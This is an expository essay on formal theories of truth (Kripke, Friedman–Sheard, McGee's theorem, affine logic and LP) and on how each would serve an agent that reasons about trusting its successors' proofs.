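In the strong Kleene scheme, "if D then D" means "not D, or D". When D is the liar sentence, neither half has a truth value, so the whole has none. The liar's instance of the T-schema, "D is true if and only if D", also lacks a value. The truth table shows that its two sides always match, but no true sentence of the language expresses this. Conditional proof fails as well, because D follows from D but "if D then D" is not a law. Stern (2024), in *Adequate conditionals and Kripke's theory of truth*, recalls Solomon Feferman's complaint that in such logics "no sustained ordinary reasoning can be carried on". This would be a serious loss for an agent, because its plans consist largely of conditionals.

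Adding a better "if" is difficult because the construction works only if sentences that become true stay true at every later stage. Suppose a new rule makes "if X then Y" true when neither X nor Y has a value. If X later becomes true while Y still has no value, the conditional would have to stop being true.

Stern avoids this problem by evaluating a conditional across many interpretations. An interpretation may leave some sentences without a value, and its extensions assign values to more sentences without changing the existing ones. "If X then Y" is true at an interpretation when Y is true at every admissible extension where X is true, including the interpretation itself. Every sentence of the form "if X then X" is therefore true, including "if D then D". Modus ponens and conditional proof hold, but contraposition, the step from "if X then Y" to "if not Y then not X", does not.

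Curry's paradox requires a further concession, and Stern weakens the link between X and "X is true". The two always have the same value at a central interpretation but not at all of its extensions, so truth is, in Stern's phrase, "locally but not globally naive". Curry's sentence κ, "if κ is true, then absurdity", shows why. If κ were true at the central interpretation, "κ is true" would be true there too, and absurdity would follow. So κ is not true there. By the rule for "if", there must then be an extension where "κ is true" is true but absurdity is not. κ itself is still not true in that extension, so the truth predicate applies there to a sentence that isn't true.

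An agent using this logic could infer from a claim it accepts that the claim is true, and back. But it couldn't assert the general law that if a claim is true, then it holds, because the conditional also depends on extensions where the truth predicate doesn't behave correctly. That law is close to what a parent agent would want to assume about its successor's reports.

### The Friedman–Sheard theory and McGee's theorem

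One can also keep classical logic and a single truth predicate and restrict capture and release to theorems, as the theory named after Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard does. Its truth predicate follows the classical rules for the logical words: "not A" is true exactly when A is not true, "A and B" is true exactly when both are, and "every number has the property" is true exactly when each instance is. Two further rules allow one to infer Tr(A) from a theorem A, and A from a theorem Tr(A). These rules make the theory symmetric, as *Truth and Feasible Reducibility* (2019) puts it, meaning that it proves A exactly when it proves Tr(A).

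The liar derivation fails at its first line because that line applies release to the assumption Tr(λ). The theory still proves "λ is true or ¬λ is true", but if it is consistent, it proves neither half. If it proved λ, it would prove Tr(λ) by the first rule and ¬Tr(λ) by the construction of λ. If it proved ¬λ, it would prove Tr(λ), and so λ by the second rule.

The theory is consistent but ω-inconsistent. This means that, for some property, it proves separately for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on that the number has the property, and also proves that not every number has it. No contradiction follows, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of the separate theorems. But at least one theorem must be false, as with the upward series of systems in the procrastination paradox.

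Vann McGee proved in 1985 that a theory of truth is ω-inconsistent if it includes a little arithmetic and meets four conditions:

- From a theorem A it infers Tr(A).
- It proves that A and ¬A are never both true.
- It proves that if "if A then B" and A are true, so is B.
- It proves that if every instance of a generalisation is true, so is the generalisation.

The Friedman–Sheard theory meets all four. An endless line of agents shows how the argument works. The agent on day 0 asserts, "Not every statement in this line is true." Each later agent asserts, "The statement made yesterday is true." The theory can now reason as follows:

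1. Suppose that every statement in the line is true. Then the day-0 statement is true, so "not every statement in the line is true" is true.
2. On the same supposition, all the statements from day 1 onwards are true. Together they attribute truth to every statement in the line, one by one. By the last condition, "every statement in the line is true" is then true.
3. Lines 1 and 2 make a sentence and its negation both true, which the theory excludes. So not every statement in the line is true.
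4. Line 3 is the day-0 statement, which is now a theorem. By the first condition, the theory proves that this statement is true, which is the day-1 statement, then that the day-1 statement is true, and so on.

The theory thus proves of each day's statement that it is true, and also that some day's statement isn't. The second Friedman–Sheard rule plays no part in this, so dropping it doesn't help. In *A Friedman–Sheard-style Theory for Classical Realisability* (2025), the rules for the logical words and the first rule alone give the result. (Arithmetic with a truth predicate in many-valued logic can have the same fault.)

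Suppose that an agent has to keep a repair crew on call until the untrue statement appears. It has a proof that one will appear, but for any given day it also has a proof that that day's statement is true. The crew waits forever, much as the agent with the button did. A plan that ends after a thousand days is safe, because the theory can prove each of the thousand statements true and so correctly proves that they all are. The false theorem that an untrue statement will appear does harm only when a plan relies on something happening with no time limit.

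The damage is also confined to claims about truth. *Truth and Feasible Reducibility* reports that Volker Halbach reduced the theory to a Tarski-style hierarchy with one level for each whole number. What the theory proves about plain arithmetic is therefore correct, and an agent that reasoned about its gates in arithmetic alone would not go wrong. But "whatever my successors assert is true" is a claim about truth that covers an endless line of successors, so this guarantee does not extend to it.

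McGee's theorem is related to Löb's. In *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, Stern (2017) considers the property a sentence has if it remains true however many times "it is true that" is put in front of it. If one may infer "every number has the property" from infinitely many separate theorems, one for each number, then this iterated truth obeys the three derivability conditions, and Löb's theorem holds for it. But the theory also proves that iterated truth never applies to an absurdity, so by Löb's theorem it proves an absurdity. Restricting capture and release to theorems therefore blocks Löb's theorem for any finite number of iterations, but not for all of them together.

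Halbach (2025), in *Diagonalization and the Paradoxes*, concludes that a consistency proof alone cannot show that a theory of truth is free of paradox. One example is the "no future" paradox, which Leon Horsten and Hannes Leitgeb found in 2001. It comes from treating "it will always be the case that" and "it has always been the case that" as predicates of sentences, with standard rules such as "whatever is so will always have been so". The resulting theory proves that absurdity will always be the case. This can be right only if there are no later moments, a belief that would be a serious problem for an agent that plans.

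Some classical theories avoid McGee's result because they do not count all their own theorems as true. In Bjørdal (2026), *Visibilism and Visibility Theory*, a predicate "visible" works much like a truth predicate. The theory has as axioms that whatever is visible holds, and that a generalisation is visible if all its instances are, but each axiom has instances that are not visible. An agent using such a theory would rely on principles that are not always true by the theory's own standard.

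### Numbered systems for agents

In the agent model, the descending series of systems from T₃ to T₀ corresponds to Tarski's hierarchy. If the systems are sound, the series prevents endless delay, but it allows only finitely many successors.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising series of theories, which Fallenstein had found in 2013. The indices increase without end, and each Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, but only for claims of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a computer can check ψ(ℓ) for any given ℓ. If the environment is computable, ψ(ℓ) can be "There is no flood in the first ℓ days".

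It is surprising that such a series exists, since one expects the trust to run out somewhere. One way to build it is to attach a condition to the trust. Let Tₙ consist of first-order arithmetic and this axiom:

> If no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The diagonal lemma allows each system to refer to the next in this way. For any particular n, Tₙ can check the condition by calculation, and so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Consistency is enough for Tₙ to trust Tₙ₊₁'s proofs of "every ℓ" claims. If such a claim were false, Tₙ₊₁ could find a counterexample by calculation, so proving the claim would make Tₙ₊₁ inconsistent.

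If ZFC is consistent, then so is every Tₙ. To prove this, first suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let N be the smallest code of a contradiction. From T_N onwards the condition fails and the extra axiom does nothing, so these systems are as reliable as arithmetic. T_N₋₁ adds only the true statement that T_N is consistent, and the same holds at each step back to T₀. ZFC can carry out this argument, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, every Tₙ is consistent. Now suppose some Tₙ were inconsistent. ZFC could verify the contradiction and so prove that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC can prove that only if it is inconsistent.

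This series allows an endless line of successors, none weaker than first-order arithmetic. Trust is not quite equal, since each system proves the next one consistent but the next cannot prove its predecessor consistent. The series does prevent endless delay, because "the agent will press the button some day" is not an "every ℓ" claim, so the parent is not generally entitled to accept its successor's proof of it.

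An agent in this line cannot count on a simple proof that the line never ends. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) reports that Friedman, Craig Smorynski and Robert Solovay independently found endless computable series of this kind, but that a weak system of arithmetic can never prove that each member of such a series proves the next consistent. In the construction above, the claim that each member does so amounts to the consistency of ZFC.

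The trust cannot extend much further. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) shows a limit for claims of the form "for some m, and every ℓ, ψ(m, ℓ)", such as "from some day on, the gates never fail". No program can list an endless series of sufficiently strong systems that are all correct about such claims and each prove that the next one is correct about them. When the trust also covers claims about every set of numbers, *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) rules out any such series of correct systems, whether or not a program can list it.

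Most goals are not of the "every ℓ" form, but Fallenstein and Soares show how to convert many of them. Suppose each day's utility lies between 0 and 1 and later days count for less, with weights 1, ½, ¼ and so on. To prove that a new act is at least as good as the fallback, the agent proves a claim about every pair of cut-off days. The claim credits the new act with the utility it really earns up to its cut-off and with a utility of 1 on every later day. It credits the fallback with what it earns up to its own cut-off and nothing afterwards. If the new act is really worse, the claim fails for some pair of cut-offs. For example, suppose the fallback is to press a button now, which earns 1 today, and the new act is to wait for ever, which earns nothing. After two days, the most that waiting could still earn is ¼ + ⅛ + …, or ½, which is less than 1. The method assumes that the utilities and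 weights are computable fractions with a computable total. It still allows an endless line of successors, and the discounting prevents endless delay.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) explored a way for parent and successor to share a single system, which they called parametric polymorphism. The system adds a constant κ, which stands for a whole number that the axioms don't specify. It has a trust axiom for each formula φ: if κ > 0 and the system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) holds. Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly, because the axiom gives the agent φ(κ − 1) rather than the φ(κ) that the system proved. The system is also sound if arithmetic is, by induction on κ. When κ = 0, the trust axiom has no effect, so every theorem holds for 0. The axiom is then true for κ = 1, because it only requires the theorems to hold for 0, so every theorem holds for 1 as well. The same step applies to each later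 number.

Suppose the agent at the dam acts only if it can prove that there will be no flood in the next κ days, counting today. Its successor will take over tomorrow with the same system and rule. By the trust axiom, whatever the successor does will keep the town dry for κ − 1 days starting tomorrow. If today is also safe, the town stays dry for all κ days, so the agent can approve the successor, and the successor can approve another in the same way. A designer who sees that the proofs hold for every value of κ can conclude that there will never be a flood.

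This comes closest to meeting both demands, but only for goals that one can state in terms of κ. The agent proves safety only for κ days and can't draw the designer's conclusion. If the goal is that someone presses the button some day, the trust axiom yields only "if κ is above 0, someone will". That doesn't give the agent the proof it needs to wait, so it presses the button. But for the same reason, it can't hand the job to a reliable successor on trust alone.

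## Dropping contraction

Tarski, Kripke and the Friedman–Sheard theory all limit what a truth predicate can do. As a result, Tarski's theory needs fixed levels, Kripke's lacks a suitable conditional, and Friedman–Sheard proves false theorems about infinite sequences. Logicians who drop contraction instead accept the T-schema for every sentence, including the liar, and keep modus ponens, conditional proof and cut. They reject only the step from line 3 to line 4 of the liar derivation, where two uses of Tr(λ) become one.

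The best argument for dropping contraction is that the liar, Russell's paradox and Curry's paradox all depend on it, whereas restricting truth does not help with Russell's set and changing "not" does not help with Curry's sentence. Zardini (2015), in *Getting one for two, or the contractors' bad deal*, compares how theories that deny excluded middle, non-contradiction or contraction handle the liar and Curry's paradox. He wants a single treatment of both paradoxes, and a ban on contraction provides one.

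Dropping contraction also preserves much of what people expect of truth. The theory in *Truth without contra(di)ction* (Zardini 2011) keeps excluded middle and non-contradiction as laws, as well as the principle that valid arguments lead from truths to truths. In Kripke's smallest fixed point, by contrast, "the liar is true or it is not" has no truth value.

The mistake is also understandable. Unlike a false law about "if", which would cause trouble every day, a false law about how many times an assumption is used could go unnoticed for centuries, because it does no harm with ordinary sentences and ordinary proofs don't count uses.

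### Affine logic and its two kinds of "and"

Affine logic has identity, weakening and cut, but not contraction. The table gives its rules for the logical words, with the two rules for naive truth in the last row.

| Sentence | To prove it | To use it as a premise |
|---|---|---|
| A ⊗ B | from Γ ⊢ A and Δ ⊢ B infer Γ, Δ ⊢ A ⊗ B | from Γ, A, B ⊢ C infer Γ, A ⊗ B ⊢ C |
| A & B | from Γ ⊢ A and Γ ⊢ B infer Γ ⊢ A & B | from Γ, A ⊢ C, or from Γ, B ⊢ C, infer Γ, A & B ⊢ C |
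| A → B | from Γ, A ⊢ B infer Γ ⊢ A → B | from Γ ⊢ A and Δ, B ⊢ C infer Γ, Δ, A → B ⊢ C |
| Tr(A) | from Γ ⊢ A infer Γ ⊢ Tr(A) | from Γ, A ⊢ C infer Γ, Tr(A) ⊢ C |

The negation ¬A is short for A → ⊥.

Logicians call ⊗ the multiplicative "and", and & the additive "and". To prove A ⊗ B, one proves A from some premises and B from others, and the conclusion depends on both lists together. To prove A & B, one proves each part from the same list, which counts only once. When using A & B as a premise, one can choose either part but not both. If tea and a biscuit cost one coin each, one coin buys "tea & biscuit", a choice between them, while "tea ⊗ biscuit", which is both, costs two.

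In classical logic the conjunctions ⊗ and & are equivalent, so one word is enough for both. Weakening lets us derive A & B from A ⊗ B, because the list A, B proves A and also proves B, and so proves A & B. Deriving A ⊗ B from A & B requires contraction, because we use one copy of A & B to prove A and a second to prove B, and only contraction reduces the two copies to one.

The difference between the conjunctions ⊗ and & matters when modus ponens is written as a single sentence. Affine logic proves "if A ⊗ (A → B), then B", since ⊗ supplies both parts. It does not prove "if A & (A → B), then B" in general, because & supplies either part but not both. If it did, substituting a Curry sentence for A would give a proof of B.

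"Or" also splits into an additive and a multiplicative form. To prove the additive "A or B", one proves A or proves B. The multiplicative "A or B" means ¬A → B, so excluded middle in this form is ¬A → ¬A, which is uncontroversial and holds even for the liar. But the multiplicative "or" supports only a weak kind of proof by cases. If C follows from A and also from B, then "A or B" yields only "C or C", which can be weaker than C without contraction. The familiar derivation of the liar paradox, which uses proof by cases on excluded middle, therefore fails as well.

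Grishin's and Zardini's systems allow several conclusions to the right of the turnstile, implicitly joined by multiplicative disjunction, so they must drop contraction on that side too. Naive truth yields ⊢ Tr(λ), Tr(λ), and contracting the two conclusions would give ⊢ Tr(λ), from which absurdity follows. The rest of the argument needs only single-conclusion sequents.

### Where the liar stops

Without contraction, the liar derivation goes through unchanged as far as line 3, Tr(λ), Tr(λ) ⊢ ⊥, and stops there. Line 5 of the full argument concludes ¬Tr(λ) from no premises, which requires a proof of absurdity from a single Tr(λ). Conditional proof can move one of the two copies across the turnstile, but this gives Tr(λ) ⊢ ¬Tr(λ), which is line 1 again. *Non-contractability and Revenge* (Murzi and Rossi, 2018) sets out the classical derivation in full, and contraction occurs only once in it,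 in a short proof that is then used twice.

Affine logic does prove some odd-looking things about the liar. Line 3 implies ¬(Tr(λ) ⊗ Tr(λ)), roughly "it is not the case that λ is true and, separately, λ is true". Since ¬Tr(λ) also leads to Tr(λ), the multiplicative "λ is true or λ is true" is a theorem. In classical logic, the first would imply ¬Tr(λ) and the second Tr(λ), but neither inference is valid in affine logic.

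Russell's and Curry's paradoxes stop at the same line.

### Why naive truth is then consistent

The consistency proof has to rule out every derivation of a contradiction, since blocking one may leave others. It uses cut elimination, a method Gerhard Gentzen introduced in the 1930s, which converts any proof into one that doesn't use the cut rule.

There is no proof of ⊢ ⊥ without cut, because no other rule can have ⊢ ⊥ as its conclusion. The rules for using a premise all put a sentence to the left of the turnstile, as do identity and the principle that everything follows from ⊥, but ⊢ ⊥ has nothing on the left. The rules for proving a sentence put a compound or Tr(A) on the right, and ⊥ is neither.

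The remaining step is to show that cuts can always be removed. *Non-contractive logics, paradoxes, and multiplicative quantifiers* (Nicolai, Piazza and Tesi, 2022) does this with a single measure of proof size, adapted here to the rules above. A starting line has size 1 and may contain idle premises, so the proof needs no weakening later. A rule that continues a single proof adds 1. A rule that joins two proofs and pools their premises, as ⊗ does, gives the sum of their sizes. The rule for proving A & B gives the larger of the two sizes, plus 1. The key result is that if a cut joins two cut-free proofs of sizes m and n, then some cut-free proof of the same conclusion has size at most m + n.

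A cut on A ⊗ B can be replaced by a cut on A and a cut on B. For example, a proof of A of size 3 and a proof of B of size 4 make a proof of A ⊗ B of size 7. This is cut against a proof of size 6, which consists of a proof of size 5 that uses A and B as separate premises and one more step that combines them into A ⊗ B. The total is 13. Cutting the proof of A into the proof of size 5 instead gives size 8 at most, and then cutting in the proof of B gives 12. The two new cuts involve smaller proofs than the old one, so repeating the procedure must come to an end.

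A cut on Tr(A) is even simpler. If the proofs on its two sides end with the rules for truth, we can delete both of those steps and cut on A instead, which reduces the total by 2.

Self-reference could have caused a problem in this last case, because A may be longer than Tr(A). With the liar, the procedure replaces a cut on Tr(λ) with a cut on ¬Tr(λ), which contains Tr(λ). The usual argument for classical logic relies on the sentence in the cut getting simpler, and here it gets more complicated. But the affine argument depends only on the size of the proofs, not on the length of the sentence. Petersen (2022), in *On Zardini's rules for multiplicative quantification as the source of contra(di)ctions*, is inclined to judge whether a system is "truly contraction free" by whether one can eliminate its cuts without an induction on the complexity of the cut sentences.

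With contraction, removing a cut can make a proof larger. Suppose that ⊢ Tr(λ) has a proof of size 5, that Tr(λ), Tr(λ) ⊢ ⊥ has a proof of size 4, and that contraction merges the two premises in one more step. Removing the cut between these proofs requires a separate proof of each premise, so the proof of size 5 is used twice and the total size rises from 10 to 14. In classical logic with naive truth, cut elimination can never finish on the liar, since it would have to end in a cut-free proof of absurdity, and none exists.

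Even in affine logic, removing a cut can copy a proof in one case. If the cut lies below the rule for &, both branches above may need the same premise, so the premise's proof has to be written into each branch. The size still doesn't grow too much, because only the larger branch is counted at the rule for &. Nicolai and colleagues changed the measure because an earlier proof by Andrea Cantini, which used three measures at once, did not deal properly with this case.

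The system obtains the liar sentence from a name l that refers to the sentence ¬Tr(l), and it has no axioms of arithmetic. The result therefore shows that naive truth is consistent with self-reference in affine logic, but not that it is consistent with everything an agent might want to add, such as arithmetic.

### From Fitch to Zardini

The idea is older than the name "affine logic". In 1936 Frederic Fitch published a system without any counterpart to Curry's operator W, which turns a function of two arguments, f(x, y), into f(x, x). W reuses an argument as contraction reuses a premise. Fitch later tried another approach, which nLab's *axiom of full comprehension* describes as a "global" restriction. This approach bans no rule but accepts a proof only if one can remove its detours. Two lemmas may then each have an acceptable proof while their combination has none, which makes it awkward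 to build on earlier results. The ban on contraction is local, so one can check it one step at a time.

V. N. Grishin applied the idea to sets, first in a Russian article of 1974 and then in Grishin (1982), in *Predicate and set-theoretic calculi based on logic without contractions*. His set theory has unrestricted comprehension, so Russell's R exists along with all the other sets. The consistency proof is the one just given, with "u is a member of {x : φ(x)}" in the place of Tr(A) and φ(u) in the place of A. Nicolai and colleagues in fact treat truth and membership as cases of one general rule, and they show that one instance of their system is Grishin's theory in different notation. They add that "property theory" might be a better name, since nothing in it makes sets with the same members identical. (Grishin already knew that some natural axioms for sets bring contraction back.)

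Contraction also affects what a computer can decide. Classical predicate logic, the logic of "every" and "some", is undecidable, which means no program can tell for every sentence whether the logic proves it. Affine predicate logic without the exponential operator is decidable. Roughly, a program can search backwards from the conclusion, and the search ends because no rule copies a premise. Grishin also showed that whatever this logic doesn't prove fails in some finite model. With naive sets, the search may never end, because replacing "u is a member of {x : φ(x)}" with φ(u) can make a sentence longer. Cantini proved that Grishin's set theory is undecidable by reproducing combinatory logic, a simple model of computation, inside it. Nicolai and colleagues leave open whether the theory with a truth predicate for sentences only is decidable.

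A system need not reject contraction everywhere. The theory in *A consistent theory of attributes in a logic without contraction* has unrestricted comprehension and a consistency proof, and it still proves a form of contraction for a wide range of sentences.

Zardini applied the approach to truth in 2011, and much of the later debate concerns his theory. Its propositional part, which covers "and", "or", "if" and "not" but not "every" or "some", is affine logic with only the multiplicative forms of "and" and "or". A sentence and the claim that it is true are interchangeable in all ordinary contexts. Zardini offered a consistency proof for the whole theory, including new rules for "every" and "some". That proof fails, and those rules restore contraction, as Petersen shows. The propositional part is unaffected, because the proof by Nicolai and colleagues covers its rules.

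### The liar at one half

A second way to see that the propositional theory is consistent is to assign numbers to sentences. Łukasiewicz extended his three-valued logic to one in which a sentence can have any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Fjellstad and Olsen (2020), in *IKT^ω and Łukasiewicz-models*, give the clauses. If A has value a and B has value b, then

- ¬A has value 1 − a,
- A → B has value 1 if a ≤ b, and otherwise 1 − a + b,
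- A ⊗ B has value a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative,
- A & B has the smaller of a and b.

Tr(A) has the same value as A. The liar λ is equivalent to ¬Tr(λ), so its value v must satisfy v = 1 − v, and the only solution is ½.

To see which arguments are valid, call 1 − a the shortfall of A. A sequent holds if the shortfall of its conclusion is no greater than the shortfalls of its premises added together, and a premise that occurs twice counts twice. Modus ponens passes this test, since A → B has a shortfall exactly as large as the amount by which B's exceeds A's. Every rule in the table above passes it too, as do weakening and cut. Contraction fails on the liar:

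| Line | Sequent | Total shortfall of premises | Shortfall of conclusion | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tr(λ) ⊢ ¬Tr(λ) | ½ | ½ | yes |
| 2 | Tr(λ), ¬Tr(λ) ⊢ ⊥ | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | Tr(λ), Tr(λ) ⊢ ⊥ | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | Tr(λ) ⊢ ⊥ | ½ | 1 | no |

Since λ has the value ½, λ ⊗ λ has the value ½ + ½ − 1 = 0. "If λ, then λ ⊗ λ" therefore has the value ½, whereas "if λ, then λ & λ" has the value 1. When a sentence has a value strictly between 0 and 1, joining it to itself with ⊗ makes a stronger claim than stating it once.

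The doubled Curry sentence, equivalent to κ → (κ → π) with π false, has no consistent value in the three-valued logic, but here it takes the value ⅔. Then κ → π has the value ⅓, and κ → (κ → π) has the value 1 − ⅔ + ⅓, which is ⅔ again. With three arrows the value is ¾, and with n arrows it is n/(n + 1), so no finite set of values is enough for all of these sentences.

A value always exists because each clause gives a result that varies continuously with a and b. A sentence about its own truth therefore corresponds to a continuous curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, with heights from 0 to 1. Such a curve must meet the diagonal somewhere, and any point where it does gives a value for the sentence. For several sentences that refer to each other, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable values exist.

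Every theorem of propositional affine logic has value 1 in such a model, so the logic cannot prove absurdity. This argument works whether or not the fractions represent degrees of truth, as long as they obey the rules. Fjellstad and Olsen note that one can add naive truth even to the version with "every" and "some", as long as the language lacks certain functions on the names of sentences. With those functions, the theory becomes ω-inconsistent.

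### What could justify the ban

None of this explains why contraction should fail. The usual explanation comes from linear logic, introduced by Jean-Yves Girard in 1987, which treats premises as resources that are used up. Suppose the basin below the dam has room for one more release of water. This supports opening either the first gate or the second, but not both.

The obvious objection is that using a truth does not use it up. The basin example works only because the facts change when the water arrives. "At noon the basin had room for one release" is just as true after a hundred uses, and a careful planner would write the premise that way. With the liar sentence, it is even harder to see what could be in limited supply. The logician John Myhill said in 1975 that restricting contraction is natural from the point of view of proofs, but that "no form known to us is philosophically natural".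 Murzi and Rossi quote him with some sympathy.

Defenders can reply that they accept the complaint for ordinary truths. Zardini proved that contraction returns for any sentence φ if φ implies φ ⊗ φ and the multiplicative "φ or φ" implies φ. Someone who accepts both conditions for "the gate was open at noon" may use that premise as often as she likes. Theorems meet the conditions automatically, since a proof of φ from no premises can supply a second copy of φ whenever an argument needs one. Defenders deny that every sentence meets the conditions, but they still have to explain what is different about the liar, apart from the fact that contraction on it leads to paradox.

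Zardini answers that paradoxical sentences express "unstable" states of affairs, which lead to others incompatible with them. If the liar sentence λ is true, that leads to its not being true, and the two cannot obtain together. So one may assume Tr(λ) and move on to ¬Tr(λ), but one may not then combine ¬Tr(λ) with Tr(λ), as if the starting point were still in place. On this account, a second use of the premise is illegitimate because the first has led to a situation that rules the premise out, not because the first has used it up.

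Murzi and Rossi find this notion of instability hard to make precise. One could count φ as unstable if some ψ follows from φ but the theory doesn't prove φ ⊗ ψ. Then any sentence the theory fails to prove is unstable, even a true one such as a Gödel sentence of arithmetic. Or one could count φ as unstable if some ψ follows from φ and the two together give absurdity. But "0 is equal to 0" follows from anything and contradicts "0 is not equal to 0", so the latter would count as unstable even though it is simply false.

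Zardini (2019) returned to the idea in *Instability and Contraction* and defended it at length. He could reply that instability is metaphysical and that no purely logical definition will capture it. The revision theory of truth would still pose a difficulty. It also starts from instability, revising the values of sentences in stages, and the liar switches between true and untrue without end. This picture counts against contraction, but equally against other principles that Zardini wants to keep. Someone who rejects contraction because of instability would need to explain why instability undermines only the structural rules. For now, the case for banning contraction rests mostly on the ban's formal success.

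### How reuse at will brings the liar back

If some truths can be used any number of times, it seems reasonable to have a word for that. Linear logic has one, the exponential !, and !A means roughly "A, as often as you like". It has three rules here:

- Use: from Γ, A ⊢ C infer Γ, !A ⊢ C. Whoever has A at will has it once.
- Reuse: from Γ, !A, !A ⊢ C infer Γ, !A ⊢ C. This is contraction, but only for sentences that begin with !.
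- Promotion: if every premise in Γ begins with !, then from Γ ⊢ A infer Γ ⊢ !A. A conclusion that rests only on reusable premises is itself reusable, and so is a theorem, which rests on none.

With these rules one can translate classical logic into affine logic by marking the sentences that a proof reuses with !. The operator addresses the objection that truths are not used up, but together with naive truth it restores the paradox. Let λ now be a sentence equivalent to ¬!Tr(λ), "it is not the case that this sentence is reusably true".

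1. Tr(λ) ⊢ ¬!Tr(λ). By release and the construction of λ.
2. !Tr(λ) ⊢ ¬!Tr(λ). By the rule of use.
3. !Tr(λ), !Tr(λ) ⊢ ⊥. By cut with !Tr(λ), ¬!Tr(λ) ⊢ ⊥.
4. !Tr(λ) ⊢ ⊥. By the rule of reuse.
5. ⊢ ¬!Tr(λ). By conditional proof.
6. ⊢ λ. By the construction of λ.
7. ⊢ Tr(λ). By capture.
8. ⊢ !Tr(λ). By promotion, since line 7 has no premises.
9. ⊢ ⊥. By cut, from lines 8 and 4.

Nicolai and colleagues state that linear and affine logic with exponentials are both inconsistent if the naive truth rules apply to sentences containing exponentials. Weakening makes no difference, since none of the nine lines uses it.

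The truth values lead to the same conclusion. For !A to have the same value as !A ⊗ !A, that value x must satisfy x = 2x − 1 or x = 0, so x is 1 or 0. Since !A implies A, and ! applies to whatever is fully true, !A has to be 1 when A is 1 and 0 otherwise. This function jumps, so the curve for a sentence can cross from one side of the diagonal to the other without meeting it, as the new liar's curve does. If the liar's value is 1, then !Tr(λ) is 1 and the liar should be 0. If its value is less than 1, then !Tr(λ) is 0 and the liar should be 1.

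A designer who wants naive truth therefore can't have an unrestricted exponential. She could give up use, reuse or promotion, since the derivation needs all three. She could also keep them and restrict the truth rules to sentences without !, which blocks the derivation at lines 1 and 7. That would again separate sentences to which the truth predicate fully applies from those to which it doesn't, much as Tarski's levels do.

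## Accepting contradictions or dropping cut

Naive truth is also compatible with contraction if the liar derivation fails at some other step. Graham Priest and other logicians accept that the liar is both true and untrue, but deny that every other sentence follows. Pablo Cobreros, Paul Egré, David Ripley and Robert van Rooij keep every classical inference, but deny that two valid inferences can always be joined into a longer one. Under either approach, an agent could still use a premise any number of times. The two logics have the same three truth values but define validity differently.

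### The Logic of Paradox

In the Logic of Paradox (LP), which Priest published in 1979, a sentence can be true only (t), false only (f), or both true and false (b). "Not A" is true if A is false and false if A is true, so it has the value b whenever A does. A → B is short for "not A, or B".

| A | B | ¬A | A and B | A or B | A → B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | f | t | t | t |
| t | b | f | b | t | b |
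| t | f | f | f | t | f |
| b | t | b | b | t | t |
| b | b | b | b | b | b |
| b | f | b | f | b | b |
| f | t | t | f | t | t |
| f | b | t | f | b | t |
| f | f | t | f | f | t |

These are the strong Kleene tables that Kripke used, with "both" in place of "no value". An argument is valid in LP if its conclusion is at least true (t or b) in every case where all its premises are.

The liar λ must have the same value as its own negation, so it has the value b. Both λ and ¬λ are then at least true, but "all numbers are prime" can still be only false. The liar derivation therefore fails at line 2, which infers absurdity from a sentence and its negation.

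Any of Kripke's fixed points can be turned into a model of the whole theory by giving the value b to every sentence that lacked a value. Each sentence X still has the same value as "X is true", and a biconditional whose two sides have the same value is always at least true. So, unlike in Kripke's theory, every instance of the T-schema holds in LP, including the liar's. "0 = 1" is still only false, so the theory doesn't prove everything.

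A logic is paraconsistent if a contradiction does not imply every sentence. A designer could use one to stop a corrupted database from implying every sentence, without believing that any contradiction is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* distinguishes this use from dialetheism, Priest's view that some contradictions are true, and from trivialism, the view that everything is true.

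The drawback of LP is that modus ponens is invalid, as the sixth row of the table shows. If A is b and B is f, then A and A → B are both at least true, but B is not. LP does allow a weaker inference from A and A → B to "either B, or both A and not A". Inferring B is safe when A is free of contradiction, but LP doesn't identify which sentences are.

### Curry's sentence and a better "if"

The failure of modus ponens also blocks Curry's paradox. Let κ be equivalent to Tr(κ) → π, where π is "all numbers are prime". Giving κ the value b satisfies this equivalence, since b → f is b by the sixth row. So κ is at least true, and so is "if κ is true, then all numbers are prime", but π doesn't follow from them.

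A conditional that does not support modus ponens is a poor tool for planning, so advocates of LP usually add a stronger one. Suppose A ⇒ B has the value of B when A is at least true (t or b), and the value t when A is false only (f). This makes modus ponens valid. But if π is f, a Curry sentence κ equivalent to κ ⇒ π has no possible value. If κ is t or b, then κ ⇒ π is f, and if κ is f, then κ ⇒ π is t. With naive truth, such a conditional gives a proof of π.

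This new conditional also obeys contraction, the step from A ⇒ (A ⇒ B) to A ⇒ B, and Curry's argument relies on having both contraction and modus ponens. A dialetheist who wants modus ponens must therefore find a conditional without contraction. This is a restriction like the affine logician's, and she needs it because accepting contradictions deals with the liar but not with Curry's paradox.

### Priest's comparison of Löb and Curry

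Löb's proof follows Curry's argument with "provable" in place of "true", and both use contraction and then modus ponens. Logicians accept Löb's result as a theorem but dismiss Curry's argument as a fallacy, and Priest argued in Inference (2021) that they have no good reason to treat the two differently.

The usual explanation is that the logic is fine in both cases and the T-schema is at fault, just as the reflection principle holds only for sentences that are already provable. Priest finds this comparison misleading. Those who restrict the T-schema think some of its instances are untrue, whereas if the axioms of arithmetic are sound, every instance of □A → A is true, and the instances at issue are only unprovable. Since to prove something is to establish it, these instances seem true by the meaning of "prove", and an axiom system for arithmetic ought to prove them. If one does so without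 proving everything, Löb's proof must contain an invalid step, and Priest suspects contraction and modus ponens.

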